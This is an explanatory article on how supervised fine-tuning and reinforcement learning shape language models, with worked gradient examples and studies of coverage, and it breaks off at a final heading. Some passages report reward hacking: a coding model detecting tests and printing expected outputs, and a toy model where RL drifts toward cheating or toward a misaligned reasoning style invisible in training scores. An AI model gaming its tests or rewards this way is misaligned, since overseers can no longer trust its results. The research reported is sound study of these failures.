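# Reinforcement learning and new supervised data in refining language models

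## What post-training is and the two ways it changes a model

Post-training is the training that developers give a language model after pretraining to make it useful, safe and consistent in character. The two main methods are supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL). In SFT, developers supply answers to a set of prompts and train the model to make those answers more likely. In RL, the model writes the answers, a person or program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Leading models such as ChatGPT and Claude now go through many rounds of training after pretraining, according to Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

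### What a pretrained model does

Given the tokens so far (words or pieces of words), a language model computes a probability for each token that could come next. To generate text, a program draws the next token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. In pretraining, developers run the model over web pages, books and code, and adjust its parameters to make the token that actually came next more probable. This data often amounts to 5 to 50 trillion tokens, according to Lambert's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (2026).

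Pre-training produces a base model, which continues text. The model may hold every fact that a good answer needs and still not give one, because a document can continue in other ways after a question. OpenAI introduced InstructGPT, a post-trained version of its model GPT-3, in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (January 2022). OpenAI gave both models the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences". GPT-3 produced more prompts of the same kind, about gravity, relativity and the big bang, which is a reasonable guess about the sort of page where such a line appears. InstructGPT's answer began "People went to the moon".

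The boundary between pretraining and post-training is somewhat unclear. Many developers add a stage between them, called mid-training, to teach the model about a field such as medicine or programming. In *Q&A 3*, Lambert says mid-training and SFT are almost indistinguishable in some ways, because developers now use both to start teaching models to reason step by step.

### The same prompt under each method

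Suppose a developer wants the base model to answer the moon-landing prompt properly. Lambert, who uses this prompt for teaching, gives two possible answers. One reads like a short encyclopedia entry on the Apollo program and mentions descending to the surface and collecting samples. The other tells the child that people built a special rocket, walked around on the moon and came home safely.

Under SFT, someone has to write or choose the answer, and here the developer would choose the one about the special rocket. For each token in that answer, training adjusts the parameters to make that token more probable, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The model writes nothing during this process. Training does not mark the encyclopedia entry as a worse answer; the entry loses probability only because the probabilities of all answers must sum to one. After training on thousands of prompt-answer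 pairs with many kinds of prompts, the model also answers prompts that were not in those pairs.

In RL, nobody supplies an answer. The model receives the prompt and writes several answers, say four. Each complete answer is a rollout. When a model works with tools, a rollout is the whole sequence of its actions, such as every search, file edit and test run. In this example, one rollout might explain the landing plainly and score 0.9, two might read like an encyclopedia and score 0.4 each, and one might be a list of further prompts and score 0. The average would be 0.425. Common RL algorithms compare each rollout with an average of this kind, so the plain answer becomes more probable, the list becomes less probable, and the encyclopedia entries become slightly less probable. The updated model then writes new rollouts, and the process repeats.

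SFT cannot push poor answers down. RL can, and Lambert considers this a huge difference between the methods because it lets a model learn from its own mistakes. But if the base model wrote lists of prompts every time, all four rollouts would score 0 and RL would have nothing to reinforce. A model's coverage is the probability it gives to good answers before RL begins. Developers usually run some SFT first, partly to raise coverage.

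In RL terms, the policy is the model seen as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. On-policy data is text sampled from the model being trained, like the four rollouts above. Text from people or other models is off-policy data.

### Where the scores come from

People can easily say which of two explanations suits a six-year-old better, though no program can check whether an explanation is suitable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators therefore compare pairs of answers, and developers train a separate reward model on their choices. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a score. Developers usually assume that the chance of annotators preferring answer A to answer B depends only on A's score minus B's, through an S-shaped curve. A difference of 0 means even odds, and a difference of 2 means that annotators prefer A about 88% of the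 time. Once the reward model predicts the annotators' choices well, it can score any number of rollouts without them. Today much of the feedback also comes from AI models.

For some tasks, a program can check the model's output directly, by comparing the final answer to a mathematics problem with the correct answer or by running tests on code. The score from such a check is called a verifiable reward, and it needs no reward model.

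Developers can also train a model on comparisons without RL. Preference optimisation trains directly on pairs of answers, making the preferred one more likely relative to the other. The best-known version is direct preference optimisation (DPO). Lambert roughly estimates that it reaches 80% or more of the final performance, and it is far simpler and cheaper to run.

All of these scores are proxies for what the developer wants, but RL trains the model to raise the score itself. This can lead to reward hacking, where the model gets a high score in a way the designers did not intend. For example, a coding model can get a perfect score by detecting the tests and printing the expected outputs, without writing a working program. Reward models can lead to less blatant forms of reward hacking, because they only approximate the annotators' choices, which in turn approximate what the developer wants.

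### Measuring how far a model has moved

One common protection is to keep the model close to where it started. This requires a measure of the distance between two probability distributions, and the standard choice is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. For distributions p and q over possible answers y,

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) · ln( p(y) / q(y) ).

For example, a model might have only two possible answers to the moon-landing prompt. Before RL, it gives the encyclopedia entry a probability of 0.9 and the plain explanation 0.1. After RL, it gives each 0.5. The divergence of the new policy from the old one is 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). If the two distributions are the same, the divergence is 0. It isn't a true distance, because it depends on the order in which the distributions are compared. A model that moves from 0.5/0.5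 to 0.9/0.1 has a divergence of about 0.37 nats from its starting point.

In RLHF, training maximises the average reward minus β times this divergence, where β is a number that the developer sets. With β at 0.1, the move of 0.51 nats improves the objective only if it raises the average reward by more than 0.051. A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. Many developers drop the penalty when rewards are verifiable, because they reason that a check against the true answer is harder to over-optimise than a learned model of human preferences. Lambert notes that the Chinese developer DeepSeek kept the penalty for its reasoning model R1, while the report on another Chinese model, Kimi K3, doesn't mention it.

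### Two questions inside one contrast

Developers now also get supervised data from sources other than people, so it is no longer accurate to describe SFT as learning from people and RL as learning from experience. That description was about right for InstructGPT, because people wrote most of the demonstrations.

Some SFT data still comes from human demonstrations, and some comes from the model being trained. In rejection sampling, developers draw many answers to each prompt from the model, score them, keep the best and run SFT on those. The largest source is perhaps other models. A student model trains on rollouts from a stronger teacher model, which is a form of distillation. For example, all the answers in OpenThoughts-3, a collection of reasoning problems, come from one reasoning model, QwQ-32B. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026)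 surveyed applied work from 2023 to 2025 and found a continuing shift in training data from labels obtained through commercial interfaces towards text generated by open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

The contrast between SFT and RL mixes the question of who wrote the training text with the question of whether the model receives a text to copy or a score for a text. The answers vary independently, which gives four combinations.

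| | The signal is a text to copy | The signal is a score |
|---|---|---|
| **People or other models wrote the text (off-policy)** | SFT on human text; SFT on a teacher's rollouts | Preference optimisation on pairs from other models |
| **The model in training wrote the text (on-policy)** | Rejection sampling, then SFT on the best answers | RL, with one score per answer; on-policy distillation, with one score per token |

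Rejection sampling is hard to classify. A score determines which of the model's answers are kept, but the training step doesn't use the score or the rejected answers. The kept answers are also strictly on-policy only at the start of training, because once the model has trained on some of them, the rest come from a slightly older version of the model.

In on-policy distillation, the student model writes the text, as in RL, and a teacher model grades every token. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* sorts the methods by how much feedback each gives. RL feedback is sparse because a solution of several thousand tokens may be graded only as right or wrong, with no hint of where the mistake was. SFT and on-policy distillation give feedback on every token. The lab compares the methods to ways of learning chess. RL is like playing without a coach and hearing only who won. Off-policy distillation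 is like watching a grandmaster, whose moves are excellent but occur in positions a beginner rarely reaches. On-policy distillation is like having a teacher grade each of the beginner's own moves.

Comparing SFT on human answers with RL changes both who wrote the training text and the kind of training signal. If the RL model turns out better, safer or less prone to forgetting, the comparison alone isn't enough to tell which change was responsible. Training a third model by SFT on its own best answers would help separate the two effects.

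### How the recipes changed

InstructGPT set the pattern for the first years of post-training. According to figures that Lambert collects, OpenAI ran SFT on roughly 10,000 examples, trained a reward model on comparisons for 33,000 prompts, and then ran RL against that reward model on 31,000 prompts. OpenAI reported that this procedure used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining, yet its annotators preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

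By 2024 the recipes had more stages, and some used hardly any RL. Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, describe how Meta trained Llama 3 in six rounds. In each round Meta trained a reward model, sampled several answers to every prompt, kept the best, ran SFT on them and finished with DPO. It used the reward model only to select answers. Tülu 3, an openly documented model from the same year, began with SFT on about a million examples, mostly generated by models such as GPT-4o. It was then trained on about a million preference pairs, followed by a short RL run on about 10,000 prompts with verifiable rewards.

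RL was central to the training of DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025. DeepSeek first trained a preliminary model, R1-Zero, by running RL directly on a base model, without SFT. It filtered R1-Zero's reasoning into more than 100,000 examples for a first round of SFT, then ran RL on reasoning problems until scores levelled off. It sampled about 800,000 answers, roughly three quarters of them on reasoning, from the resulting model for a second round of SFT, and finished with an RL stage that combined verifiable rewards and reward models. Most of the data in both SFT rounds therefore came from models already trained with RL.

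Post-training recipes in 2026 tend to train several specialist models and then combine them into one. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash set the example. After a shared SFT stage, the company trained specialists in separate domains by further SFT and RL, then used on-policy distillation to train one final model with guidance from all of them. DeepSeek V4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra each draw on more than ten specialists. Lambert and Timbers give two reasons for this approach: mixing mathematics, coding and agentic tasks in a single RL run eventually improves one ability while worsening another, and separate teams can build specialists in parallel. Microsoft also trained three specialists by RL for its MAI-Thinking-1, but combined them with ordinary SFT on their rollouts before a final round of RL.

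### How much of the computing goes into it

Laboratories rarely publish how they divide their computing power, so the best available figures come from outside. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that post-training and RL rose from 5% of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined compute in the first quarter of 2024 to 55% in the fourth quarter of 2026, while pretraining fell from 67% to 7%. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) reproduces the firm's chart via the news site OfficeChai and marks the later quarters as estimates.

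The percentages may not be exact, but their direction fits other evidence. In June 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* still described spending on RL as generally small compared with pretraining. SemiAnalysis' later *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of improvement came from post-training and RL alone.

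Pretraining probably kept growing while its share of computing fell, but RL grew much faster. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold between 2023 and 2025. If the SemiAnalysis shares are roughly right, 7% of the total in late 2026 is probably more computing than 67% was in early 2024.

Much of the expense comes from producing the rollouts. A short answer about the moon landing takes almost no time to generate, but models now train on tasks that take hours. Lambert cites Microsoft AI data on a million rollouts from one day of a training run. The median software engineering rollout lasted 93 minutes and took 249 turns.

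## How a training example and a reward move a model's probabilities

Training on a rollout slightly changes the model's parameters, making some text more likely and other text less likely, whether the rollout took a second or 93 minutes to generate. A few lines of mathematics show why RL mostly strengthens what a model already does, while SFT can teach it an answer it would almost never have written.

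### The two objectives

Write π(y | x) for the probability that the model gives to answer y after prompt x. In SFT, developers take prompts and answers from a dataset and maximise the average of

log π(y | x).

The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. In RL, developers take only the prompts from a dataset and maximise the average reward r of the answers that the model writes:

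J = Σ π(y | x) · r(x, y), summed over all possible answers y.

In both cases, the training program computes the gradient, the direction of parameter change that raises the objective fastest, and takes a small step in that direction. Jiang and colleagues compare the two gradients. The SFT gradient is the average of ∇ log π(y | x) over the dataset, and the RL gradient is the average of r(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x) over the model's own answers. The shared term, ∇ log π(y | x), is the direction that makes answer y more likely. SFT gives this term the same weight for every answer in the dataset, good or bad, while RL weights it by the reward for each answer the model wrote.

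RL algorithms usually replace the reward with the advantage, which is the reward minus the average reward for that prompt. This makes the steps less noisy without changing their average direction.

### An example with three answers

A real model has billions of parameters, and its possible answers are too many to list. It helps to shrink the problem to one prompt with three possible answers, where each answer i has its own adjustable number s_i, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

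π_i = e^(s_i) / Σ e^(s_k), summed over all answers k.

Adding 1 to an answer's logit makes that answer about 2.7 times as likely relative to each of the others.

For this small model, the gradients are simple. An SFT step on answer j changes the logit of each answer i by

(1 if i = j, otherwise 0) − π_i.

An average RL step changes it by

π_i · A_i,

where A_i is the advantage of answer i. The second formula follows from the first. Each time the model samples an answer j, RL makes the SFT step for that answer, multiplied by A_j. Averaged over everything the model might sample, the "minus π_i" parts cancel, because the advantages average to zero, and π_i · A_i is left.

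Suppose the model gives the three answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The first two are correct and earn a reward of 1, and the third is wrong and earns 0. The average reward is 0.9, so the advantages are 0.1, 0.1 and −0.9. The table compares one average RL step with one SFT step on answer 2, both at step size 1.

| | Answer 1 (correct) | Answer 2 (correct) | Answer 3 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
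| Probability at the start | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| Change in logit from RL | +0.06 | +0.03 | −0.09 |
| Probability after RL | 0.614 | 0.298 | 0.088 |
| Change in logit from SFT on answer 2 | −0.6 | +0.7 | −0.1 |
| Probability after SFT on answer 2 | 0.322 | 0.590 | 0.088 |

Both steps cut the wrong answer's probability to about 8.8%, so a developer who looked only at the success rate couldn't tell them apart. Of the two correct answers, answer 1 began twice as likely as answer 2. RL raised that ratio to about 2.06, whereas SFT cut it to about 0.55. RL made answer 2 slightly less likely, although answer 2 earned full reward, because answer 1 gained faster. SFT lowered answer 1's probability the most, although answer 1 was also correct, because it had the most probability to lose.

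The SFT step is much larger here, but developers choose the step size separately for each method, so the size matters less than the direction.

Most of RL's effect in this example comes from the failures. The model already succeeds nine times out of ten, so a correct answer has an advantage of only 0.1, while the wrong one has an advantage of −0.9. Of the 0.06 that answer 1 gains on average, 0.054 comes from rollouts in which the model wrote answer 3 and training lowered that answer's probability.

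SFT and RL also stop changing the model at different points. If a dataset contains each answer i with frequency q_i, the average SFT change is q_i − π_i, which reaches zero when the model's probabilities match the data. A dataset with equal numbers of answers 1 and 2 therefore moves the model towards giving each answer half the time, whatever its starting probabilities. Under RL, by contrast, any mixture of answers 1 and 2 earns full reward, so the final mixture depends on the starting one.

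### Why the likelier answer keeps gaining

The research group Geodesic studied this dependence in a 2026 toy model with the same softmax over three actions. In the first case, two actions earn the same high reward and the third earns less. Whichever of those two starts out more likely eventually dominates, which Geodesic calls a rich-get-richer dynamic.

The proof starts from the logarithm of the ratio π_1/π_2, which is s_1 − s_2. Under RL it changes at the rate π_1·A_1 − π_2·A_2. Equal rewards mean equal advantages, so this rate is (π_1 − π_2)·A, where A is the shared advantage. A is positive as long as the model still gives some probability to a worse answer, and π_1 − π_2 is positive because answer 1 started ahead. The ratio therefore rises, which keeps answer 1 ahead, so the ratio never stops rising. Geodesic credits the first proof to *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures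 of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026), which also showed that the probability of every answer with less than the best reward shrinks towards zero.

Their proof lets us calculate how far this goes in the three-answer example. When the probability of the wrong answer has fallen from 10% to 1%, answer 1 is about four times as likely as answer 2. When it reaches 0.1%, answer 1 is about ten times as likely. In theory, the probability of answer 2 eventually approaches zero, but the process becomes very slow because the advantage of a correct answer equals the remaining probability of a wrong one.

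All of this describes the average step. Real training samples a limited number of rollouts, so chance also affects the result. Geodesic simulated runs that started with the two good actions exactly tied, and an average step would have kept them tied. Instead, the action that happened to be sampled more often in the first few steps gained a lead, which made it more likely to be sampled again, and runs from the same starting point ended with very different probabilities. Larger batches and smaller steps reduced these differences.

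Geodesic then made the rewards unequal. An honest attempt at a task succeeds 80% of the time, for an average reward of 0.8, while cheating always gets a reward of 1. If both start equally likely, the model learns to cheat, but if cheating starts out rare enough, it learns the honest solution first. Suppose the model begins by making an honest attempt 20% of the time, cheating 2% of the time and failing otherwise, for an average reward of 0.18. Each behavior's logit rises by its probability times its advantage, which is its own average reward minus 0.18. The logit for honest attempts rises by 0.2 × 0.62, or 0.124, and the logit for cheating by only 0.02 × 0.82, or about 0.016.

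The lead doesn't last. Once the model makes an honest attempt 99% of the time and cheats the remaining 1%, its average reward is 0.802. An honest attempt now earns slightly less reward than average, and cheating earns far more. From there, every average step moves probability towards cheating, slowly at first. In this model, enough RL always ends in the behaviour with the highest reward, so a good starting point only delays cheating. With small batches it may not even do that, since some simulated runs sampled the cheating solution early and learned it from starting points where the average steps first led to honesty.

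In the last case, the reward does not distinguish between two behaviours at all. The toy model has an aligned way of thinking and a misaligned one, which succeed equally often on the training tasks. On other tasks, the misaligned one mostly fails. Geodesic varied how common each was at the start, and the training curves were identical. Only tests on other tasks showed which way of thinking had become dominant, and it was the one that had been more common at the start.

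### The same effect in a real model

Barzdukas and colleagues built this situation in a small language model, Gemma 3 1B. They labelled multiple-choice science questions either "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B", with the label placed before the question. They then used SFT on 1,500 transcripts to teach the model to answer as one of two characters, Alice or Bob, with roughly equal chances. Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B. Bob does the reverse. Finally, they ran RL only on questions labelled A and rewarded correct answers.

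The model began answering as Alice almost every time, though the reward didn't depend on the name. On the same questions, accuracy rose from 40% to 63% under label A and fell from 40% to zero under label B. The model still had the knowledge to answer under label B, but RL had selected the character that refused to use it. The 63% was not a gain over the original Gemma model, which scored 65% on these questions before Barzdukas and colleagues trained it. The pattern held in three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

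This case is artificial because the researchers put the two characters in the network. But it confirms that RL on a real network can behave like the toy model when SFT has produced distinct behaviours for RL to select between.

### What the toy model leaves out

Geodesic says that its toy models don't prove that the same effects occur in language models. The toy models have only three actions and a single task. Each action also has its own logit, whereas all the answers of a real model depend on the same parameters. These shared parameters allow either method to generalise. In a real model, lowering the probability of one irrelevant list of prompts also lowers the probability of other such lists, including ones the model has never written.

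The rich-get-richer effect also depends on the exact form of the training step. Natural gradient ascent measures the size of a step by how much the probabilities move, rather than the logits. Barzdukas and colleagues point out that this turns the toy model into the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory, in which each answer's probability grows at a proportional rate equal to its advantage, however common the answer is. Two equally rewarded answers therefore keep the same ratio. A KL penalty also counteracts the effect. The policy that maximises reward minus β times the divergence gives each answer its old probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the total is one. In the three-answer example, the ratio of answer 1 to answer 2 would end at 2, where it began.

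So the winner-takes-all outcome is specific to plain policy gradients without a penalty, which is roughly what many developers now use for verifiable rewards. But none of these variants tends to raise the probability of the less likely of two equally good answers relative to the other.

### Answers that the model never samples

The factor π_i in the RL step has a harsher consequence for rare answers. A softmax never gives any answer a probability of exactly zero, so in principle RL could find and reinforce anything. In practice it has to sample the answer first. If a model succeeds with probability s on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

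1 − (1 − s)^n,

a formula that Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, use to separate what a model could write in theory from what anyone will observe. For an answer with a probability of one in a million, 10,000 attempts give a chance of about 1%. A million attempts give only 63%. When DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, it sampled each question 16 times per step, and 16 attempts would turn up such an answer about once in 60,000 tries.

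At step size 1, an SFT step on the one-in-a-million answer raises its logit by 0.999999, while the average RL step at the start raises it by less than a millionth. If the remaining probability is split as in the example above, about ten SFT steps make it the most likely answer.

How common good answers must be before RL can take over from supervised training depends on the task. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, 2026) studies the parity problem, which is to determine whether a string of d bits contains an odd or even number of ones. It proves that a simplified linear model learns the problem efficiently through next-token training followed by RL, provided the share of long demonstrations in the training data isn't exponentially small in d. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) reports a consistent result from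 a controlled experiment on arithmetic puzzles, in which RL selected among the strategies that SFT had taught and improved them, but was never seen to produce a new one.

### How much a reward can teach

A pass-or-fail reward carries very little information. If the model succeeds with probability p, then learning the result of one attempt provides, on average,

−p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂ (1 − p)

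bits. This reaches its maximum of 1 bit when p is one half. In the three-answer example, where the model succeeds 90% of the time, it is about 0.47 bits. At a success rate of 1% it is 0.08.

A model can learn from every token of a target text. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that a token of web text provides about 3 bits of information for most of pretraining. By the same estimate, RL provides less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens on long reasoning problems, and less than 1 bit per million tokens on tasks that take an agent a million tokens.

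The gap in information between RL and SFT is probably smaller than the gap between RL and pretraining, because the text in SFT datasets is often easier to predict than web text. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu et al.) reports the perplexity that a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 assigns to other models' solutions. These perplexities correspond to about 0.3 bits per token for R1's solutions to one group of competition problems, and about 3 bits per token for Claude Sonnet 4's solutions to harder problems. Even at the lower figure, a 10,000-token solution contains about 3,000 bits, while its grade contains at most one.

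If RL supplies few bits, a model should need few trainable parameters to store them. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* tested this using LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes a model's weights and trains a small add-on to each weight matrix. The rank of an add-on determines how many parameters it has. The lab trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, or about 320,000 bits at one bit per attempt. Add-ons of rank 1, the smallest possible, have about 3 million parameters in total for this model, and they matched full training, in which every parameter can change. But in SFT on the Tülu 3 and OpenThoughts-3 datasets, low-rank add-ons fell behind as training went on, apparently because they had run out of capacity.

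By the same count, the 5.3 million rollouts in the RL run that produced R1-Zero supplied at most 5.3 million bits. Thinking Machines predicts that a low-rank add-on could reproduce the run's result.

RL often improves a model within a few dozen steps, even though each reward carries only a few bits of information. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, proposes that those bits all concern success at the task, while most of the bits in a target text concern something else. A worked solution to an algebra problem also teaches the writer's choice of words, the order of the steps and the layout of the equations, and the SFT loss gives a token of phrasing the same weight as a token that determines whether the solution is correct. This would explain why RL can improve a capable model so quickly but can't teach a language from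 scratch, which takes far more bits than rewards supply.

As evidence, the essay says that SFT on a model's own successful rollouts does worse than RL, although it supplies many more bits from the same text. However, this kind of SFT also discards the failures, which caused most of the change in probabilities in the three-answer example. How the bits are targeted may well matter, but this evidence can't separate that effect from the effect of using failures.

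The bit counts are also only upper limits. The Oxford essay warns that a model may not learn everything in a signal, and that rewards for partial success can carry more than one bit. Some bits are more useful than others. Someone learning to write a program nearly always benefits from knowing whether it runs, but the exact wording of a hasty forum comment is seldom useful.

### SFT as RL with a hidden reward

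The SFT gradient is equal to the average RL gradient under a particular reward. The model samples its own answers, and an answer earns 1/π(y | x) if it exactly matches the one in the dataset and 0 otherwise. In the three-answer example with answer 2 as the target, the reward for answer 2 is 1/0.3, or about 3.33. The average reward is 1, so the advantages are −1, 2.33 and −1. Multiplying them by the probabilities gives −0.6, +0.7 and −0.1, the same as the SFT changes in the table.

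The hidden reward in SFT is zero for a correct answer worded differently from the target. It also grows as the target gets less likely, so an answer with a probability of one in a million earns a reward of a million. This large reward cancels the small factor π_i in the RL step, which is why SFT can teach answers that RL would never find. It also means that the examples with the lowest probability under the model change it the most.

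Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, attribute SFT's weaker performance on new problems to this hidden reward. Their method, dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), multiplies the loss on each token by the probability that the model already gives that token. This cancels the division by π and leaves a constant reward of 1 for reproducing the target. Applying the same correction to whole answers would shrink the SFT step in the example from −0.6, +0.7 and −0.1 to −0.18, +0.21 and −0.03. DFT works token by token because the probability of a thousand-token solution is so close to zero that multiplying by it would stop learning.

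The change takes one line of code, and it beat standard SFT on several difficult benchmarks in mathematics and programming. But a token to which the model assigns a probability of one in a million now gets a millionth of the weight it had in SFT, so DFT is much less able to teach the model something unfamiliar. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* reports that DFT helps in certain reasoning domains but is unstable on other tasks.

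Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, use a different argument to reach a related conclusion, that SFT on answers filtered to keep the successes raises a lower bound on the RL objective. Let π be the model in training and π_ref the policy that wrote the answers. The average reward of π equals the average, over answers from π_ref, of the reward r times the ratio π/π_ref. Applying the inequality z ≥ 1 + log z, which holds for any positive z, to this ratio shows that the RL objective is at least as large as the average of r · log π plus a constant. When r is 1 for the answers that passed the filter and 0 for the rest, that average is the SFT objective on the filtered data, up to a constant factor. The bound is tight while π is close to π_ref and loosens as training moves π away.

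They illustrate the drawback with two levers. The left one gives a reward half the time and the right one always does. A policy that picks between them at random produces twice as many successful right pulls as successful left ones. SFT on only the successful pulls gives a model that pulls the right lever two thirds of the time, with an average reward of 5/6, up from 3/4, but RL would learn to pull the right lever every time. SFT falls short because its data includes the left pulls that succeeded but not the ones that failed.

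Putting the failures back and training the model away from them is dangerous on a fixed dataset. In RL, lowering an answer's probability also makes the model write it less often, so training pushes it down less and less. A failure in a fixed dataset recurs in every pass, and training can keep lowering its log-probability without limit. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) notes that removing the negative examples prevents this collapse but keeps the model near the policy that generated the data, so developers have to sample new answers to make further progress.

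Qin and Springenberg instead weight each kept example by q/π_ref, where q is a slightly older copy of the model in training. Answers that have become more likely than they were under π_ref therefore count for more. In the lever problem, if each round of training continued until the model fitted the weighted data, the odds of pulling right would rise from 2:1 to 4:1, then 8:1, and so on towards certainty. This is much closer to RL, and it shares RL's tendency to concentrate on one answer. The method caps the weights because a few examples can otherwise dominate the training.

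In their main test, Qin and Springenberg trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 curated reasoning examples. The weighted version scored 66.7% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, against 56.7% for ordinary SFT on the same data, a difference of three problems out of 30. The score rose from 60.6% to 64.1% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and there was hardly any gain on the MATH500 benchmark. Qin and Springenberg didn't have access to the model that wrote the examples, so they used the starting model in place of π_ref. The results suggest that the weighting helps but don't show by how much.

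A better score after SFT may also be the wrong goal when RL comes next. In *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained small models on logic puzzles with a range of reweighted SFT losses, then put each through identical RL, and the rankings changed. For a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, training only on tokens to which the model already gave fairly high probability produced the best result before RL and the worst after it.

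The paper's own method, PEAR, weights each token by how likely the model is to write the rest of the example, compared with the policy that produced the example. If the model would almost never continue that way, the token gets little weight, because RL will rarely revisit that path. After RL, the same Qwen3 model solved 38.3% of the puzzles when it was first trained with PEAR and 13.1% when it was first trained with ordinary SFT. Both runs used the same examples and rewards, though the experiments cover only models of up to 8 billion parameters.

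## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or selects among existing ones

A model usually scores higher after RL. It may have learned to solve problems that were beyond it, or it may now reliably solve problems that it used to solve only occasionally. Accuracy on a single attempt can't distinguish these explanations, so researchers give the models from before and after RL many attempts at each problem and check whether the gap in scores remains.

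### Many attempts at each problem

The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Pass@256 is closer to a measure of coverage, because a solution with a probability of 1% turns up at least once in 256 attempts about 92% of the time. To reduce noise, researchers draw n attempts at each problem, where n is at least k, and count the c correct ones. They then average

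1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

over all problems, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked from the n are all wrong. For a problem with 2 correct attempts out of 256, pass@1 is 0.8% and pass@128 is about 75%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, applied this measure to mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. RL-trained models solved more problems at k = 1, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, their base models caught up and usually overtook them. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version at k = 128.

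RL can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@256. Suppose a base model solves problem A 10% of the time and problem B 1% of the time, and RL changes these figures to 90% and 0%. Pass@1 rises from 5.5% to 45%, while pass@256 falls from about 96% to 50%. Yue and colleagues found signs of this in real models. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model solved 23 of the 30 problems in the AIME 2024 competition at least once, while its RL-trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

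They also followed one model through a longer run, training it on 2,000 competition problems and testing it on 821 others.

| RL steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

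Yue and colleagues checked whether the base model was guessing, since the answer to an AIME problem is a whole number below 1,000. They removed easily guessed problems and read the solutions to the hardest of the rest. The base model had solved seven of these. One case was ambiguous, and five of the other six had at least one valid line of reasoning. The results in programming were similar, and a program rarely passes all its tests by luck. Loss of variety doesn't fully explain the gap, since sampling more randomly from the RL-trained model to match the base model's variety helped only slightly.

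The evidence that RL fails to widen coverage is stronger than the evidence that RL narrows coverage. Yue and colleagues compared six RL algorithms on new problems. All six more than doubled pass@1, but pass@256 stayed within about two points of the base model's. Three of the six were marginally above the base model at pass@256, as were all six on the easier MATH500 benchmark.

By contrast, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1's solutions stayed clearly above its base model at every k. This fits the mathematics, because SFT, unlike RL, can raise the probability of a solution that the model would never have sampled.

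### Longer and broader training

Liu, Diao and colleagues argued in *ProRL* (2025) that prolonged RL expands the range of problems a model can solve. Krishnamurthy and colleagues never saw RL produce a new strategy in their experiments, but accept that new abilities appear to emerge from continued RL on challenging problems. They count *ProRL* among several studies in which RL kept improving models, particularly with well-designed mixtures of problems.

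Longer training alone is probably not enough to add abilities, since coverage fell as Yue and colleagues trained for longer. But they used only 2,000 training problems. Between steps 150 and 450, accuracy rose by 16 points on those problems and by only 3 points on new ones. Much of the later training therefore probably went into fitting the training set. Training on far more problems, and more varied ones, might give a different result.

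The training stage before RL also seems to matter. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (*RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, 2026) trained a language model from scratch and tried RL at many points during pretraining. After only about 4 billion tokens, RL applied directly to the model raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When they ran SFT first, RL raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32. But SFT can't fully explain the narrowing, because Yue and colleagues also saw it in mathematics experiments that applied RL directly to base models.

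AI systems solved several famous open problems in mathematics in 2026, which shows that pretraining, SFT and RL together can lead to proofs that no person had written. These results don't show how much RL contributed, because that would require giving the same models as many attempts before RL as they had after it.

### Choosing a strategy and getting better at it

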